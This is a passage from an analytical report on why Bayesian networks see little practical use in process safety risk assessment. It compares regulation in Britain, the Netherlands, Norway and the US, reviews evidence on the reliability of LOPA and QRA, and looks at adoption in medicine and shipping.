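Britain applies these requirements through its Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations (COMAH), which have stayed in force since it left the EU. The operator must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. In practice this means reducing the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must adopt a further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

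There is more than one accepted way to show this. Research funded by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that regulatory guidance, QRA and risk matrices (grids that combine a category of likelihood with a category of severity) each have strengths and weaknesses, depending on the situation. It also noted that a cost–benefit analysis alongside a QRA can justify a safeguard on economic grounds.

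The instructions for reviewing the reports are similarly flexible. The HSE guidance on highly flammable liquids tells assessors to judge whether the hazard identification and risk analysis are "fit for purpose". They must also check that the operator has quantified the extent and severity of representative accidents, which requires fire and explosion calculations that a Bayesian network doesn't perform. For explosives sites, HSE's *Risk analyses or 'predictive' aspects of comah safety reports* allows a small group of knowledgeable people to estimate likelihood and consequences by judgement. This first assessment can be purely qualitative, although HSE expects it more often to include some numbers.

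A network can nevertheless help a company apply the legal test of ALARP. In the illustrative reactor, the same people maintained the trip and the relief valve. Assuming the strong link between maintenance and failure, separate crews would reduce the accident frequency by 0.0000225 a year. Suppose that a rupture would kill two people, the plant has 20 years left, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is 0.0000225 × 2 × 20 × £2 million = £1,800. If the company applies a factor of ten in favour of safety, it should spend up to £18,000 on separating the crews.

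LOPA would show no benefit from separating the crews, because it already assumes that the two devices fail independently. The network could therefore change the decision about a cheap measure even where it would not change the safety integrity level of an expensive one. But a sensible manager might separate the crews without any calculation.

The same test is why the Sellafield assessor demands firmer data in high-risk safety cases. Ahmed writes that QRAs "must be accurate and robust" because the law requires operators to demonstrate ALARP. This is one operator employee's interpretation of the law, and he doesn't report that HSE had refused a Bayesian network or demanded such evidence from him.

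Since the Piper Alpha inquiry, the regime for British offshore installations has relied on the safety case, a document in which the operator argues that its installation is safe. Pasman and Rogers describe the assurance process behind safety cases as setting requirements without stating how to fulfil them. An operator could include a Bayesian network in its safety case. Researchers have also proposed using Bayesian networks to calculate how much confidence a reader should have in the safety case's argument.

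The second use has not gone well. Pasman and Rogers report a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve techniques for measuring confidence in a safety case. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, and each of the five calculated its probabilities differently. Graydon and Holloway were able to construct an example for each of the twelve in which the technique gave an implausible answer. These networks model the strength of an argument, so the result doesn't count against networks that model a reactor's valves and leaks. But a regulator who had read the study would have reason to question a number from either kind before trusting it.

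### International standards

IEC 61511 has the most influence on how companies calculate the reliability they need from a trip. Part 1 contains the requirements, and Part 3 gives guidance on choosing a safety integrity level. LOPA is one of several methods in that guidance, along with event trees and risk graphs, so a company can follow the standard without using it. Bridges and colleagues still call LOPA the preferred method for setting integrity levels.

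Several companies were already using LOPA before a standard mentioned it. An American standard of 1996 and the international drafts that followed suggested ways of choosing an integrity level, but according to Bridges and colleagues, none of them mentioned LOPA until a draft of the third part of IEC 61511 appeared in late 1999. The standard therefore probably helped LOPA spread but did not create the demand for it. Users of Bayesian networks could try to get them into a standard the same way if several companies had working versions to compare.

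The first part of IEC 61511 also requires companies to assess whether protection layers could fail together. Bayesian networks handle this problem well, but the standard allows the assessment to be qualitative. An engineer can write that the trip and the control loop have separate sensors, valves and maintenance crews without calculating anything.

The rules are more quantitative on the Norwegian continental shelf, where accidents with a yearly probability above one in 10,000 must not destroy an installation's main safety functions, such as its escape routes. NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian industry's standard on risk and emergency preparedness assessment, sets out how to plan an analysis, what it should contain and how to present the result, but it doesn't prescribe a method for calculating how often something fails. Risk OMT, which puts a Bayesian network inside a conventional offshore QRA,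 was developed under this regulatory system.

IEC 31010 is the most explicit about Bayesian networks. Its 2019 edition describes them in a joint entry with influence diagrams, in the same annex as LOPA, bow-ties, fault trees and event trees. An engineer whose manager has never heard of Bayesian networks can therefore point to an international standard. The standard offers guidance to every kind of organisation, so including a technique doesn't mean that it suits a chemical plant. Still, a regulator would find it hard to dismiss a Bayesian network as outside recognised practice.

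### Where the law prescribes the calculation

The Netherlands is small and crowded, and people live close to chemical plants. Dutch law therefore uses a numerical limit to keep new homes away from them. The individual risk of death from a site should be no more than one in a million a year at a home. Municipalities use this limit to decide where people may build, so it can affect the value of land.

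Analysts have to draw that line using Safeti-NL, a Dutch version of DNV's risk software, and a manual from RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. The manual specifies which accidents to include and how often to assume they happen. The default frequency for a pressure vessel suddenly releasing all its contents is 0.0000005 a year. The arrangement continued after the Netherlands reorganised its planning law in 2024.

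An analyst can't improve this calculation by adding maintenance quality as a parent of the relief valve. Suppose the prescribed method puts the risk at a house at 0.0000005 a year, half the limit. If a network multiplied that by 3.25, as the strong link did for the reactor's accident frequency, the risk would be 0.0000016, which is over the limit. The municipality could still allow the house, because the legal limit applies to the prescribed calculation.

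Wanting comparable results is a sensible reason for this rigidity. Pasman and Rogers say that analysts working independently can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude. If a developer's consultant and the plant's consultant could each choose their own failure rates, they would draw different lines around the same plant, and a court might have to choose between them. With a fixed calculation, both consultants should get the same answer, and similar plants in different towns should face similar restrictions.

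The disadvantage of shared defaults is that if the frequency for a vessel is five times too low, it is too low around every site in the country. Correcting it would move the lines across existing homes, so the government has a reason to change the defaults only rarely. A Bayesian network that updates its probabilities whenever a valve fails a test would be particularly unsuitable for deciding where someone may build a house that will stand for 80 years.

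The prescribed calculation applies to land use, so a Dutch operator can still use a network to plan maintenance. The research group at Delft University of Technology has also published on networks despite the prescription. In Britain and the United States, the rules have left the choice of method open for decades, yet networks have not become routine there. Nobody seems to have compared actual use by country, but if prescription were the main obstacle, we would expect more adoption in countries without it.

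### How an open rule can still favour familiar methods

Regulators can leave the choice of method open and still make some methods easier to use than others, for example by setting numerical limits. Checking a plant against Norway's limit of one in 10,000 or the Dutch limit of one in a million requires a single yearly frequency. If a Bayesian network gives a one in four chance that the true frequency is above the limit, it may be unclear under the rule whether the plant passes.

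Inspectors have also learned on other methods. Oregon OSHA, which enforces the same process safety rule in its state, expects its process safety inspectors to have experience such as investigating accidents at chemical plants, taking part in earlier process safety inspections or working in the chemical industry. Someone with this experience has probably read many HAZOPs but may never have seen a conditional probability table. Inspectors without it may check some simpler subjects, such as training and hot-work permits.

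Guidance for reviewers can have a similar effect. HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)* describes three levels of guidance for its assessors, from general principles to detailed technical advice. By 2011, the manual for assessing safety reports had 109 pages. Operators read it to find out what assessors will look for, so it also serves as advice on how to write a report. An operator whose report resembles the last one that HSE found adequate can expect fewer questions.

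LOPA is especially easy to check. For the reactor, a reviewer compares four numbers with published tables, confirms that the analyst has not counted one crew twice, and multiplies. A mistake is usually visible on one page. To properly check a network as large as SOUL's, the reviewer would have to decide whether each arrow belongs, look for missing ones, and find out where the numbers in the network's tables came from. The reviewer might reasonably ask for a conventional analysis as well, and the operator would then have to pay for both.

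Bridges and colleagues require anyone who uses a failure rate lower than the published one to defend it "statistically and in writing". They also want sites to validate the published values, but say many organisations simply take a number from a handbook and assume it applies.

Defending a failure probability statistically can take a very large number of tests. If a relief valve has a true failure probability of 0.01, the chance of 299 successful tests in a row is about 5%. A site would therefore need roughly 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.01, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.001. With 50 similar valves, each tested every two years, the first would take 12 years and the second 120. A Bayesian network is harder still to defend because many of its entries, such as the effect of poor maintenance on the trip, have no published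 value to use instead of test data.

A British offshore installation can't operate until HSE has accepted its safety case, so delay can also be expensive. If questions about an unfamiliar model delayed acceptance by a month, a platform that would earn £1 million a day would lose about £30 million. Few improvements in the analysis would be worth that to the company, even if HSE would probably accept the network in the end.

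These mechanisms are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is indirect. There seems to be no published case of a process safety regulator refusing an analysis because it used a Bayesian network, and no clear case of one accepting a network as the main evidence that a plant is safe. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization has accepted studies that use Bayesian networks. The regulatory barrier in process safety is therefore inferred, and it may be mainly that operators expect trouble and so never submit a network.

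### A regulator that wanted more probability

American pipelines are better evidence of what happens when inspection practice lags behind the rules. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) requires operators to assess risk in populated and environmentally sensitive areas. The law firm Bracewell explains in *Draft Pipeline Risk Modeling Report Issued for Public Comment* that the rules are performance-based and don't prescribe a method.

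Many operators have used index models, which add up points. In an example from slides on PHMSA's website, a shallow pipe gets 8 points, a wrinkled bend 6, a coating in fair condition 3 and moderate soil 4. The total, 21, is not a probability, and a pipe with 42 points is not necessarily twice as likely to leak. According to the slides, some currently accepted techniques can't meet the stated objectives of risk assessment, and weightings are problematic but appear "to be mandated in inspection protocols" derived from an industry standard.

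This open rule may have become less open in practice. An operator could believe that the law allowed a probabilistic model and still keep its weightings, because the inspector's form has a place for them. The slides say only that the weightings "appear" to be mandatory, so the protocols may have left operators more freedom than they thought.

PHMSA then tried to move the industry in the opposite direction. In 2015 it set up a working group on risk models, whose members included regulators, operators and national laboratory staff. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2018), a notice about the group's draft report, lists four kinds of model: qualitative, relative or index, quantitative system and probabilistic. A Bayesian network such as MARV would fit best in the probabilistic category. PHMSA issued the final guide as *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020).

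Bracewell wrote that the draft did not dictate a method but "clearly favors" probabilistic and quantitative models, and warned that these might not be practical or effective. INGAA, the association of interstate gas pipeline companies, and the trade associations that commented jointly with it said that they and their representatives made up more than half of the working group, so the industry had plenty of opportunity to make similar points.

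In the field where Bayesian networks came closest to routine use, the regulator encouraged the general type of model that includes them, while a law firm warned that such models might not suit operators. Regulators therefore do not always prefer the simplest calculation, and a regulator's encouragement is not enough to make companies adopt a particular technique.

### Norwegian operators asked for simpler rules

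Norway's offshore industry moved towards simplifying risk analysis when it reconsidered how to use it in the design of new installations. It did so even though Norway would be a promising place for richer models, since it has numerical risk limits, a standard that does not prescribe a technique, and consultancies that know how to build Bayesian networks.

Operators and consultancies developed an approach called RISP (risk-informed decision support in development projects) to help designers decide early how strong a blast wall must be or how much heat a structure must withstand. A full QRA needs details of the layout and equipment that designers don't have at the start of a project, so its results can arrive after they have made the important choices. RISP instead uses experience from earlier projects and simpler models. Designers first check that the new installation is similar enough to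 earlier ones, and analyse it in more detail where it is unusual.

Suppose 20 earlier studies of similar platforms all recommended blast walls that could withstand a pressure between 0.3 and 0.5 bar. A designer could choose 0.5 bar at once. A new study might show that 0.4 bar was enough, but by then changing the drawings could easily cost more than the steel it saved. A Bayesian network would describe the uncertainty in more detail, but the designer might still choose 0.5 bar.

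RISP is industry guidance, not a legal requirement, so it is useful evidence that the companies that pay for QRAs wanted to use fewer of them in early design. It is less informative about operating plants, where equipment breaks, staff change, and a model that accepts new evidence is more useful. RISP also depends on knowledge from earlier QRAs, so it would have been difficult to introduce in an industry that had never done them.

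## How well the conventional methods work, and the data behind them

Companies would have little reason to replace LOPA and QRA if both already gave reliable answers. Nobody seems to have tested their reliability directly, for example by comparing accident rates at similar plants that do and don't use LOPA. The evidence comes instead from reviews of finished studies and from exercises in which several teams analysed the same plant.

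### LOPA in practice

Bridges and colleagues, who were among LOPA's originators, say that sites often don't maintain their safeguards well enough to achieve the handbook values they rely on. Those values may not suit the site anyway, since a relief valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid. Most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with accept that they must inspect and test equipment, but most have no programme for testing whether people respond to critical alarms. In the reactor's LOPA, the alarm response reduces the accident frequency by a factor of ten.

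They also see analysts "cook" the numbers when a scenario misses its target, by multiplying in extra factors that may not apply. One such factor is the share of the year in which an accident is possible. In their example, loss of cooling can cause a runaway reaction only during two critical hours of an eight-hour batch. Suppose the plant runs 100 batches a year and the cooling fails once in ten years. The critical hours make up 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 2.3%, so an analyst might reduce the frequency of a runaway from 0.1 to 0.0023 a year. But if the cooling fails earlier and nobody notices, the next batch will still run away when it reaches the critical stage. Unless someone checks the cooling first, the right figure is 0.1, more than 40 times higher.

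Another of their examples is a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to stop it from freezing. The heating loses power once a year, and the temperature is below freezing for about one week in 52. Multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe about once in 50 years. But freezing weather also causes some power failures, and if it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze every year.

A Bayesian network could represent this with an arrow from the weather to the power supply. Bridges and colleagues instead tell analysts to stop using such factors, because they almost always get them wrong. Without them, the estimated frequency will often be too high, so the company may pay for a safeguard it doesn't need. But the analyst no longer has to estimate how often cold weather cuts the power.

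These are the impressions of consultants who sell LOPA studies, and the consultants don't say how many studies contained each mistake. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) did a more systematic review for HSE, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. They examined 15 of the LOPA studies that British fuel depots sent the regulator after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, seven of them in detail. The studies assessed what would happen if someone overfilled a tank.

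The most common problem was that analysts took values from the tables in IEC 61511 without justifying them for the site. Many studies also failed to show that the protection layers were independent, and the same level gauge often seemed to be part of more than one layer. Some analysts counted low staffing twice, first to argue that nobody would be near the tank and then to argue that an accident was unlikely to kill anyone. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input.

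A shared component can greatly increase the probability of failure. Five of the 15 studies multiplied the failure probabilities of two layers that each relied on people responding to a high tank level. The probability for each layer was 0.19, which is the result if the equipment and the person each fail one time in ten (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The product is 0.036. But if the same person had to respond both times and would miss both warnings for the same reason, the probability that both layers fail would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109, three times as high.

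In the 15 studies, the estimated frequency of a fatal accident before counting any protection layers ranged from 0.0000002 to 0.04 a year, a 180,000-fold difference. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the depots, which handled different fuels and received them in different ways. The review can't show how much came from differences between the analysts.

Even so, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a trip with a safety integrity level to replace or supplement the existing alarm. Chambers and colleagues considered this a good position given the problems they had found. The recommendations were therefore mostly better than the calculations behind them. This is only weak evidence for LOPA, because the Buncefield investigators had already recommended high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling, and a depot could have followed that advice without a LOPA.

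Feltoe, in *Risk reducing outcomes from the use of LOPA in plant design*, gives a better example of the method's value. A team studied a gas plant where a pipe could rupture and cause a fire. They first assumed that only people walking around the plant were exposed, but a heat calculation showed that the control room was also in danger. The LOPA put the frequency of a fatal accident at 0.0027 a year, against a target of 0.00001. The team then listed 27 possible improvements for 20 scenarios and found that moving the control room would help in ten of those scenarios.

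Feltoe is a consultant who chose this case to recommend LOPA. But the decision would have been the same if the figure of 0.0027 had been ten times too high, because the plant would still have missed its target by a factor of 27.

### The relief valve and the block valve

Companies can correct LOPA's values against their own records without changing the method. The CCPS committee did this when it set the default failure probability for a relief valve with ordinary block valves at 0.1. The lowest failure probabilities from the site studies (0.001 for the relief valve and 0.01 for the block valve) give a combined probability of 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.011, and the highest (0.02 and 0.04) give 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.059. The block valve accounts for most of the total in both cases.

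For the reactor, these probabilities give an accident frequency between 0.000011 and 0.000059 a year. The committee's default of 0.1 is simple to use but gives 0.0001, which overstates the risk by a factor of about two to nine. The default no longer applies if independent auditors show that workers leave the block valve closed less than once in 200 times. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 600 inspections without finding a closed valve, but each may take only a few minutes.

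The other option is to install better hardware. A site can fit two relief valves with a three-way valve that always keeps the path to one of them open. It can use a captive-key system that prevents start-up until the block valves are open. Or it can connect position switches on the block valves to the start-up controls.

A Bayesian network could describe the problem in more detail by including the date of the last test, whether a second person checked the block valve afterwards, and the quality of the crew's training. The plant could then distinguish a relief valve that someone worked on yesterday from one that nobody has touched for a year. But if the network gave a high probability that the block valve was closed, the sensible response would be to send someone to look at it, and a rule can require that check after every test without a model.

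A crew that forgets to reopen a block valve may also forget to switch the automatic trip back on after testing it. Under the new default, the analyst uses a higher failure probability for the relief valve but still multiplies it by the trip's as though the two mistakes were unrelated. According to Bridges and colleagues, the standards for safety instrumented functions don't count the mistake of leaving a trip switched off, and omitting this kind of mistake can make a level 1 function look like level 3.

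The correction also took a long time. CCPS commissioned the guideline in 2007 and published it in 2015. Bridges and colleagues still find that the rule about what counts as part of a safeguard is the hardest for new analysts to learn.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The evidence on how much the result depends on the analyst is better for QRA. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams, including DNV, HSE and the Dutch research organisation TNO, analysed the same ammonia storage plant for an EU project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), written by the project's coordinators, describes the results.

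The plant was real, although the coordinators disguised its surroundings. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a truck station. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Each team then analysed the plant with its usual methods, along with a common set of eleven accidents. Six teams estimated how often these accidents would happen, and the seventh counted how many barriers would have to fail for each one to happen.

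The frequencies differed so much that the coordinators asked for a second round, in which everyone used the same pipe lengths, operating hours and number of deliveries. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
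| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. One team had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others as much as 900, and the teams had also assumed very different operating hours. Plant staff could have clarified both points in a phone call, so the first-round estimates probably overstate how much real QRAs vary.

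One team split the unloading arm accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. The team found failure data only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate of 0.0021 a year "exceptionally pessimistic".

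The estimate of 0.0021 may nevertheless have been closer to the truth than the others. With ten deliveries a year, it means one failure in about 4,800 deliveries. The lowest estimate means one in 67 million, which is hard to believe when a driver can cause a failure just by pulling away too early. The more detailed model included causes that the simpler ones may have missed, but it had no data for them.

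Lauridsen and colleagues say that estimates in the second round mostly differed by one or two orders of magnitude, with the unloading arm as the exception. This somewhat understates the differences, because their summary table shows more than a hundredfold difference for four of the eleven accidents. The gap for the truck's tank widened after one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank ruptured and spilled it onto the water ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, one team expected the cloud to stay potentially lethal for 65 metres, while two others expected 10 kilometres. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents escaped into the air, others assumed that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed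 that 40% of the roof broke.

These differences affect where people may live. The teams' estimates of the average distance from the plant at which the yearly risk of death fell to one in 100,000 ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a risk of one in a million, they ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. A planner using the one-in-a-million limit could approve a house 1,200 metres away with one team's analysis and have to reject it with another's. The Dutch solved this problem by prescribing the software.

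The teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. Lauridsen and colleagues found them nearly unanimous about which were the most and least likely, and four of the six ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm first. Bridges and colleagues advise companies to trust comparisons between alternatives rather than the numbers themselves. A QRA may therefore be useful for deciding what to fix first, even if its estimate of the total risk is far off.

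Bayesian networks would probably not have brought the teams closer together. The teams differed in the data they chose, the causes they included and what they thought a scenario meant, and anyone building a network has to make the same choices and also decide which variables to connect. The results could easily have varied more, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked seven teams to build networks of one plant.

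Later work has made only limited progress towards common assumptions. *Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods* describes how nine partners compared QRAs for an imaginary hydrogen filling station. They had also hoped to agree on the parameters for such studies, but had time only for the comparison.

### Whether anyone can check the results

Agreement between teams wouldn't prove they were right. Pasman and Rogers call it "virtually impossible" to check the calculated frequency of rare, severe accidents against what happens at real plants. Suppose 1,000 plants each ran the same type of reactor for ten years. At the calculated frequency of 0.00001 a year, we would expect 0.1 accidents in total. If the true frequency were ten times higher, we would expect one accident, but there would still be a 37% chance of none. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence about which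 figure was right.

Consequence models are easier to test than estimates of how often a tank ruptures. Researchers can release a gas and measure where it goes, but there is no similar experiment for rupture frequency. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports that 21 teams compared their models between 2021 and 2024 with ammonia releases from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s.

Bridges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using data from nuclear power. They say that developers of nuclear plants had to show a meltdown frequency of no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and that hundreds of analyses arrived at that figure. The world's reactors had since run for about 9,000 reactor-years, in which we would expect 0.009 meltdowns at the predicted rate. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns and three more that they say were never made public. These counts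 give an actual frequency of between about 0.0006 and 0.001 per reactor-year, up to 1,000 times the prediction.

The comparison is rough because it includes unpublished meltdowns without a source and combines reactors of different designs from countries with different rules. But even the five published accidents would be extremely unlikely if the estimate of one in a million had been right.

Bridges and colleagues conclude from this that calculated risks below 0.0001 a year are "meaningless", because mistakes by the same operating and maintenance staff will probably outweigh everything else. The reactor's target is ten times lower, and 13 of the 15 fuel-depot studies used a target of one in a million. If Bridges and colleagues are right, these companies compared calculated risks that nobody could support with targets in the same range.

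LOPA can still lead to reasonable decisions because of the way many companies set their targets. According to Bridges and colleagues, most set them by running LOPA, or something similar, on scenarios that experts already considered well protected. Suppose a company did this with a reactor like the illustrative one, and the LOPA result of 0.00001 a year became the target. If shared maintenance made the true frequency 0.0000325 a year, the target and the calculated frequency would be too low by the same factor. A new reactor with the same safeguards would pass, as it should if the experts were right about the first one.

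A company that switched to a Bayesian network would have to recalculate its targets as well as its risks. The network would give the new reactor 0.0000325 a year, so the reactor would fail the old target despite being exactly as safe as the one the company used to set it. The argument doesn't apply where a target comes from outside the company, such as a regulator's limit on the risk to one person, because the target then has no matching error to cancel the one in the calculation.

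Since nobody can check the result of a risk assessment, Pasman and Rogers recommend an independent review of how each one was done, using a list of common flaws by Rae and colleagues. The worst flaw is a report so incomplete that nobody could repeat the analysis, followed by errors larger than the uncertainty in the events themselves, poor choices of data, and choices that experts could reasonably dispute. A reviewer with this list would probably have caught most of the mistakes in the fuel-depot studies, but couldn't have confirmed that a frequency was right.

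Reviewers can also miss an accident that the analysis leaves out. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call the identification of scenarios an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment. A HAZOP depends on experienced people thinking of everything that could go wrong, and the sessions are so tiring that the usual advice is to limit them to half a day. Software hasn't solved this yet. Only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one automated system were correct and useful, although other developers claim much better results.

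### What the data cover

QRA analysts supplement handbook values like LOPA's with databases of equipment failures and accidents. The ASSURANCE teams' sources included OREDA's data on the reliability of offshore equipment, HSE's statistics on offshore oil and gas releases, and the Dutch guidelines for QRA. They also included a 1974 survey of defects in pressure vessels and a 1975 study of a gas terminal in California. Sometimes two teams took different numbers from the same source.

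A Bayesian network can use all of these, but it also needs to know how failure depends on other conditions. Suppose that a database contains 30 leaks in 200,000 valve-years (the number of valves multiplied by the years they were in service). The average is 0.00015 leaks per valve-year, which is enough for a QRA. Suppose also that investigators blamed poor maintenance for 18 of the 30 leaks. This sounds like strong evidence that maintenance matters, but it depends on how common poor maintenance was among all the valves:

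| Share of valve-years with poor maintenance | Leaks per valve-year, poor maintenance | Leaks per valve-year, good maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009 | 0.00007 |
| 60% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

Poor maintenance makes a leak more than 13 times as likely in the first case and makes no difference in the second. To find out which is true, someone would have to grade the maintenance of the valves that didn't leak, which companies have little reason to do. Investigators may also look harder for poor maintenance after a leak, which would make the link seem stronger than it is.

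Competence, staffing and safety culture are even harder to measure, and expert estimates can differ as widely as they did for Eni's slug catcher. Companies could pool their records, but Pasman and Rogers say many are unwilling to share failure data because they fear publicity and lawsuits.

Near misses could fill part of the gap. Bridges and colleagues count it as a near miss when only the last one or two safeguards prevent an accident, or when someone finds a safeguard that wouldn't have worked. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with a loss, but estimate that companies actually report about two. These figures come from Bridges' own papers, the latest from 2012, so reporting may have improved since.

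More reports would make the estimates much more precise. If near misses happen at random, a count of 50 has a typical error of about 14%, while a count of two has a typical error of about 71%. But the larger problem is that reports aren't missing at random. Suppose two identical plants each have 50 near misses, and one reports all of them while the other reports two. A network that used these reports without correcting for the difference in reporting would rate the plant that reported all 50 as 25 times as dangerous as the other.

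### Whether thin data favours the richer or the simpler method

Pasman and Rogers see scarce data as a reason to use Bayesian methods, because these can combine different kinds of evidence and show how uncertain the result is. In their example, a standby pump has failed in two of ten starts. Conventional statistics gives a failure probability of 0.2, with a 90% range from 0.04 to 0.51, which is too wide to be of much use. Similar pumps of another brand have failed in 15 of 100 starts. A Bayesian analyst who adds these gets an estimate of (2 + 15 + 1) ÷ (10 + 100 + 2) = 0.16, with a range from 0.10 to 0.21. (The extra 1 and 2 represent the analyst's starting assumption that every probability is equally likely.)

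The narrower range is justified only if the two brands are about equally reliable. The calculation counts each start of the other brand's pump the same as a start of the company's own, so the 100 borrowed results largely determine the answer. If the company's pump is worse, the analyst will be confident in an estimate that is too low. Pasman and Rogers also describe a more complicated method that allows for differences between sources.

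An engineer doesn't need a Bayesian network for this calculation either. They can do it in a spreadsheet and use the 0.16 directly in a LOPA. This weakens the argument that engineers should use Bayesian networks because Bayesian statistics suits scarce data.

There is also some evidence that analysts understate their uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise in which several teams estimated the reliability of the same system. The teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their estimates. A Bayesian network can correctly calculate the range of its result from the ranges of its inputs, but if the input ranges are too narrow, the range of the result will be too.

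The opposite view is that a company with little data should choose the method that needs the fewest numbers. The example of the truck's unloading arm supports this, since three guessed values determined the result of a more detailed model. A LOPA uses fewer numbers, so a bad guess is easier to spot.

An analyst who leaves out an unknown number is still assuming a value for it. LOPA in effect assumes that shared maintenance has no influence, and hardly anyone with experience of a badly run plant would give zero as their best estimate. A rough guess at that influence could well be more accurate, though it would be harder to defend.

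This probably explains why a shortage of data can hold back Bayesian networks but do little harm to LOPA. Many of LOPA's values have little support in data from the plants where analysts use them, but they are published in a book and other companies use them too. Risk OMT's standard weights are a step towards a similar book for networks, and an industry committee could agree on defaults for the most common dependences, as one did for relief valves. The first edition would contain many guesses, but guesses alone have not stopped companies from using LOPA.

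## Adoption in medicine, shipping, aviation and nuclear power

Researchers have also built Bayesian networks for hospitals, ships, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Each field lacks at least one of the obstacles found in process safety. Hospitals can draw data from far more patients than process plants can from explosions, governments have paid for networks in shipping and aviation, and the nuclear industry has employed probability analysts for decades. If a single obstacle fully explained why networks are widely studied but little used, they should be in routine use wherever that obstacle is missing.

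### Medicine

In *Bayesian networks in healthcare* (2021), Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues asked why hospitals hardly use the technique. They reviewed 116 articles from 2012 to 2018, selected from 3,810 search results. The articles describe 111 systems meant to help clinicians or patients make decisions, most often by diagnosing a disease from symptoms and risk factors. Despite thousands of publications on medical networks, they found little evidence that clinicians used any in practice, and a smaller review by the same group had found no case of such use. This conflicts with Sridhar's remark that networks are more widely used in medical diagnosis than in corrosion, although he may have meant use in research.

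Medicine is a good test of the argument about rare events. A hospital that treats 2,000 patients a year for a condition that kills 5% of them records about 100 deaths a year, so it would know within a year if a network's predictions were too low by half. For the illustrative reactor, even ten years of records from 1,000 plants would not be enough to detect the same error. Yet adoption is rare in both fields, so a shortage of accidents cannot be the whole explanation.

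Data problems are nevertheless one of the six groups of barriers that Kyrimi and colleagues identified. The others are clinicians' resistance to new technology, models that clinicians don't find credible, failure to show any effect on clinical decisions, poor predictions, and no evidence that a model works for other patients or in other places. Hospitals have plenty of records, but some of the information is in free text, and even hospitals in the same country may classify it differently. Doctors also chose the treatments in these records, so a drug they give mainly to the sickest patients may look harmful even if it helps.

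As with the leaking valves, more events don't fill in a network's conditional probabilities unless somebody also records the conditions.

The list of barriers comes from people who build models. Kyrimi and colleagues found that the 116 papers discussed benefits thoroughly but rarely mentioned barriers, and seldom connected the barriers they did mention to ways of overcoming them. Kyrimi and colleagues think this lack of thought very likely explains the gap between research and practice. But discussing barriers in a paper wouldn't get a model used in a hospital. A more likely explanation is that many researchers were aiming for a publication, so they didn't need to think about what would come next.

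Regulation is not one of the six groups, perhaps because it matters little, or perhaps because researchers who never try to install a system in a hospital don't find out what a regulator would say about it. Cost appears mostly as the effort of developing a model with clinicians. According to one paper, health policymakers generally know regression models better than Bayesian networks and think of them first.

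Kyrimi and colleagues also warn that clinicians won't use a system that rarely changes their decisions, however accurate it is. In process safety, Unnikrishnan's network left the required integrity level of the shutdown valve unchanged. Similarly, a doctor has reason not to use a network that agrees with the usual scoring system in 95 out of 100 cases, unless the other five cases are serious and the network is right about them. To show that, researchers need a further study comparing decisions or outcomes with and without the network.

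The review could have missed adoption that was not reported in journals. Kyrimi and colleagues mention marketing material from the health company Babylon suggesting that the company was using Bayesian networks in development, and clients of the software company Hugin may be using a diagnostic network called Munin. Hospitals and companies may also keep such systems private. Still, the reviewers spent a year looking and would probably have found a technique in wide clinical use.

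### Shipping

The clearest case of a Bayesian network contributing to a safety rule comes from shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping, has a procedure for assessing proposed rules, called formal safety assessment. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate the risk, list possible measures, compare their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. They have some freedom in how they estimate the risk.

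In 2005 Norway used this procedure for the navigation of large passenger ships. One of the measures it assessed was an electronic chart display, which shows the ship's position on a digital chart in real time so that officers don't have to plot it on paper. The display would cost an estimated $2,000 for each life saved, and the expected savings from fewer accidents were larger than its cost.

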